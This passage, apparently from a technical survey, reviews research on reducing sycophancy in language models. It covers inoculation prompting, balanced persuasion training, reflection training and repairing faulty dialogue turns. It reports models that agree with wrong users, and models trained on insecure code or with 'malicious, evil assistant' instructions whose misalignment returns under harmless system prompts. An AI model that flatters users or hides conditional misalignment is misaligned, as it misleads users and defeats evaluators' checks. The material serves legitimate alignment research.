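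*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests for this problem. The researchers took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a message in which the user tentatively suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned on counter-examples like those of Wei and colleagues accepted the correction in 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of cases, compared with 60.9 to 75.2 per cent for models prompted to think step by step without that fine-tuning. The researchers' own method rewards each reasoning step for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer. Models trained this way accepted 64.8 to 79.6 per cent of the corrections and also resisted wrong suggestions better than the models trained on counter-examples.

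Part of the problem may lie in the models rather than the training data. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user and how often they adopted one from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21 per cent of cases and the trustworthy source's in 27 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78 and 98 per cent. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus also missed correct answers by rejecting suggestions. Prompts against sycophancy lowered both rates, as did changing the activations of open models. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning has the same effect.

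Reply length also matters. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction when a model has too little space to finish its reasoning, but not when it has enough. A developer who writes counter-examples with one-line answers may therefore weaken self-correction along with sycophancy.

The most direct remedy is to train on both kinds of pressure. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies. Some tried to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, and others were receptive or resistant to persuasion. The two models gave their first answers separately, because otherwise the second usually adopted the first one's answer. Each reply $y$ received the score

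$$s(y) = \mathrm{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y')$$

where $\mathrm{correct}(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c(y)$ is the set of replies that follow directly from $y$. A reply can therefore score well because it leads to correct answers later. Pairs of alternative replies with different scores became the data for DPO, with equal numbers of examples in which the better reply resisted and in which it gave way.

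Llama 3.1 70B answered 73.1 per cent of trivia questions correctly before the user asked whether it was sure, and only 40.1 per cent afterwards. After Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave it balanced training, it scored 73.2 per cent before the challenge and 73.4 per cent after it. When they trained it only to resist persuasion, the challenge also made little difference, but its accuracy before the challenge averaged only 43.9 per cent and varied greatly between runs. On a test with equal amounts of good and bad persuasion, balanced training raised the average accuracy of three models from 48.9 to 63.9 per cent. The test dialogues came from the same procedure as the training data, so the gain may be smaller in conversations with people.

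### Asking for the fault during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the faulty replies in the training data and adds an instruction that asks for the fault. The developer trains the model with this instruction and leaves it out when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method separately, and both called their papers *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

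Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the faulty reply less surprising. The loss on a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes from $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to $-\log p_\theta(y \mid s, x)$, where $s$ is the instruction. If $s$ already makes the reply likely, training should change the model less. The explanation also holds if training examples are treated as evidence about the assistant's character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flatterer would praise a bad plan 80 per cent of the time and a frank assistant 10 per cent. One reply praising the plan adds $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, to the log-odds that the assistant is a flatterer. If the prompt asks for praise and the rates are 90 and 75 per cent, the reply adds only 0.18.

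Wichers and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy with a small Gemma model. In the training data, the user proposed a correct solution to a problem about common divisors, and the assistant confirmed the solution and praised the user. Ordinary training on this data made the model confirm wrong solutions too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Most training instructions to praise the user reduced the model's praise but not its agreement with wrong answers. A developer who noticed only the praise could therefore inoculate against that and still have a model that agrees with wrong answers.

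They also ran one of the few direct tests on hostility, training a Qwen model on 24,000 persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit. They tried five instructions that asked for such replies during training. Four of them made the trained model less abusive than a model that was trained normally and then given a safety instruction when used. Strongly worded instructions, such as a request for "a very mean and disrespectful response", worked better than mild ones. Preliminary results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

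A related method, preventative steering, adds a vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compares this method with inoculation and computes the loss on every token, including the inoculation instruction. Computing the loss on that instruction could be a mistake in self-play, because the same model writes the user's turns and might learn to write users who ask for flattery.

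#### Where inoculation fails

Simple instructions did not work on subtler faults. In one set of experiments, models were trained on answers that cheated plausibly on programming and writing tasks, and a general request to cheat did little to prevent wider misbehaviour. The instruction that worked drew heavily on the prompt that had generated the data. A developer who told a simulated user to be furious has such a prompt, but no such prompt exists for a habit that the teacher showed without being asked.

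An inoculated trait can also return. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without a system prompt, the model mostly behaved well, but it gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". By analogy, a student inoculated with "agree with the user" might become sycophantic when a company's system prompt includes an instruction to support customers.

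Training a model on its own text, as in self-play, helped in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When they repeated the training instruction in the test, about 12 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the trivia answers itself, and about 22 per cent if Qwen3 32B had written them. Qwen3 32B did not benefit in the same way from training on its own text.

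Adding good data can also hide a fault. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 20 per cent insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers in ordinary tests, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked it to format them like code.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings the behaviour back more strongly when the model's activations are more like those under the training instruction. Developers could use this to choose which prompts to test. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a further training stage that restores the instruction and teaches the model to reply as it would if the instruction were absent.

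In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took a small set of examples without the fault, 5 per cent of the total, and repeated it until it made up a quarter of the training. They paired this clean set with varied prompts that did not ask for the fault, and inoculated the rest. In all six setups, one of which concerned sycophancy, the fault appeared less often under other prompts than it did after plain inoculation. Faulty examples in the clean set did much more harm than clean examples in the inoculated set. So a filter only has to find a few dialogues that are almost certainly free of flattery, rather than every flattering one, although the experiments did not test a real filter.

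#### Training on reflections

Counterfactual reflection training interrupts a transcript and asks the model what matters in the situation. The model learns only from its answer to that question, and never sees a corrected version of the original reply. A small experiment compared this with inoculation on the common-divisor task, using Qwen3 8B:

| Training | Agreed with wrong users | Disputed correct users |
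|---|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tuning on praise | 52.2% | not reported |
| inoculation | 5.2% | 14.7% |
| ordinary fine-tuning, then reflections | 1.8% | 54.3% |

The untrained model disputed correct users 13.2 per cent of the time. Reflection therefore looks better only if the test leaves out users who are right. In another test, the instruction "Always agree with the user" raised sycophancy to 97.4 per cent in the inoculated model and 37.4 per cent in the reflection-trained one. The 97.4 per cent figure may be partly due to ordinary obedience, since Wichers and colleagues found that models trained with and without inoculation were about equally sycophantic when told to treat the user's solution as correct. The comparison used one model, one training run and one kind of arithmetic.

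### Rewriting a faulty turn

A developer can also repair a dialogue by replacing the first faulty turn. In the invented exchange about the unpaid £200, the user suspects the sister of withholding the money, and the assistant agrees and praises the user's judgement. A better reply would be, "Waiting since March sounds frustrating. But you can't tell from the delay alone why she hasn't paid. Has she said anything about it?"

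The user's next message was "So she's a thief. Why didn't you just say so, you useless machine?" This message no longer fits, because it responds to an accusation the assistant no longer makes and ignores the assistant's new question. The developer should delete everything after the repaired turn and run the simulated user again with the same goal and temper. The user might now write, "She promised to pay at Easter and then changed the subject. She's robbing me, and you're no help." The assistant could answer, "A broken promise is a fair reason to be annoyed, and it makes this look worse than a simple delay. It still doesn't show that she never meant to pay. You could ask her for a date."

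The repaired dialogue is better training data than a flat refusal to agree, because the assistant takes the broken promise into account without giving in to the insult. But simulated users tend to be agreeable, and if they respond to the improved replies by thanking the assistant, a set of repaired dialogues could lose most of its conflict. The developer would need to check that the simulated users still push back.

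*RODS* (2026) describes a similar step for conversations about using software tools. A model receives a scenario and the correct software calls for every turn, and rewrites the user's requests so that the whole conversation makes sense. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. *Discourse Coherence and Response-Guided Context Rewriting for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation* (2026) gives an example in which a model mixed up two threads of a group chat about a laptop, so the next reply reflected a misunderstanding of the problem. Regeneration is unnecessary for the synthetic-context conversations of Graf and colleagues, because the user turns in them do not depend on the assistant's replies.

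A developer can get the replacement reply from the model itself, using fresh responses as *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes. For the sister's loan, the developer could delete "I think she's doing it on purpose", have the model answer the rest, and use that answer as the target for the original message. This works if the deleted words are only an opinion, but if they contain evidence, the model learns to ignore it. A rewritten turn may also keep faint traces of the teacher's attitude, since rewriting did not reliably stop the transfer that Draganov and colleagues studied. None of these studies tested whether repairing whole dialogues makes a student less sycophantic.

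### What a developer has to know first

The methods require different knowledge, and researchers have tested them on different kinds of text:

| Method | What the developer needs | Text used in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-examples (Wei and colleagues) | a named trait and known answers | single questions from a template |
| Pressure-Tune | a named trait and known answers | a template objection and a model-written reply |
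| Balanced persuasion | known answers | debates written by two models |
| Inoculation | a description of the trait that the model understands | mostly single requests and answers |
| Inoculation with a clean subset | the description and a few clean examples | single requests and answers |
| Reflections | situations in which the trait appears | short exchanges about arithmetic |
| Turn rewriting | a way to find the fault and a writer without it | tool-use dialogues, not tested for sycophancy |

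*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a method that does not need known answers, though the trait must still be named. The model answered a true-or-false question several times while a user pressed one view. With each response, it also predicted how often its other responses would choose each answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that were more common than predicted. The model's rate of changing its answer under pressure fell from 23 to 4 per cent. The method worked about as well as counter-examples but took much more computing power. Because the reward favours the model's own beliefs, it cannot correct a mistake the model makes without pressure.

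A developer who can't name the trait but has a cleaner teacher can train on that teacher's answers. A developer who only suspects that something is wrong can restart each round from the initial model or add real conversations, though neither is certain to help. Matching paired teachers for sycophancy requires a test for sycophancy, and tuning a simulator on real users requires their messages.

Balanced persuasion is the only method in the table for which researchers trained a model on conversations in which models wrote both sides, then tested whether it yielded to pressure. Those conversations were debates about trivia questions whose answers a program could check. The agents trained with more realistic simulated customers also learned from dialogues in which models wrote both sides, but that study measured completed tasks and unwanted actions. None of these experiments trained a model on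 conversations in which a simulated user became angrier from turn to turn.
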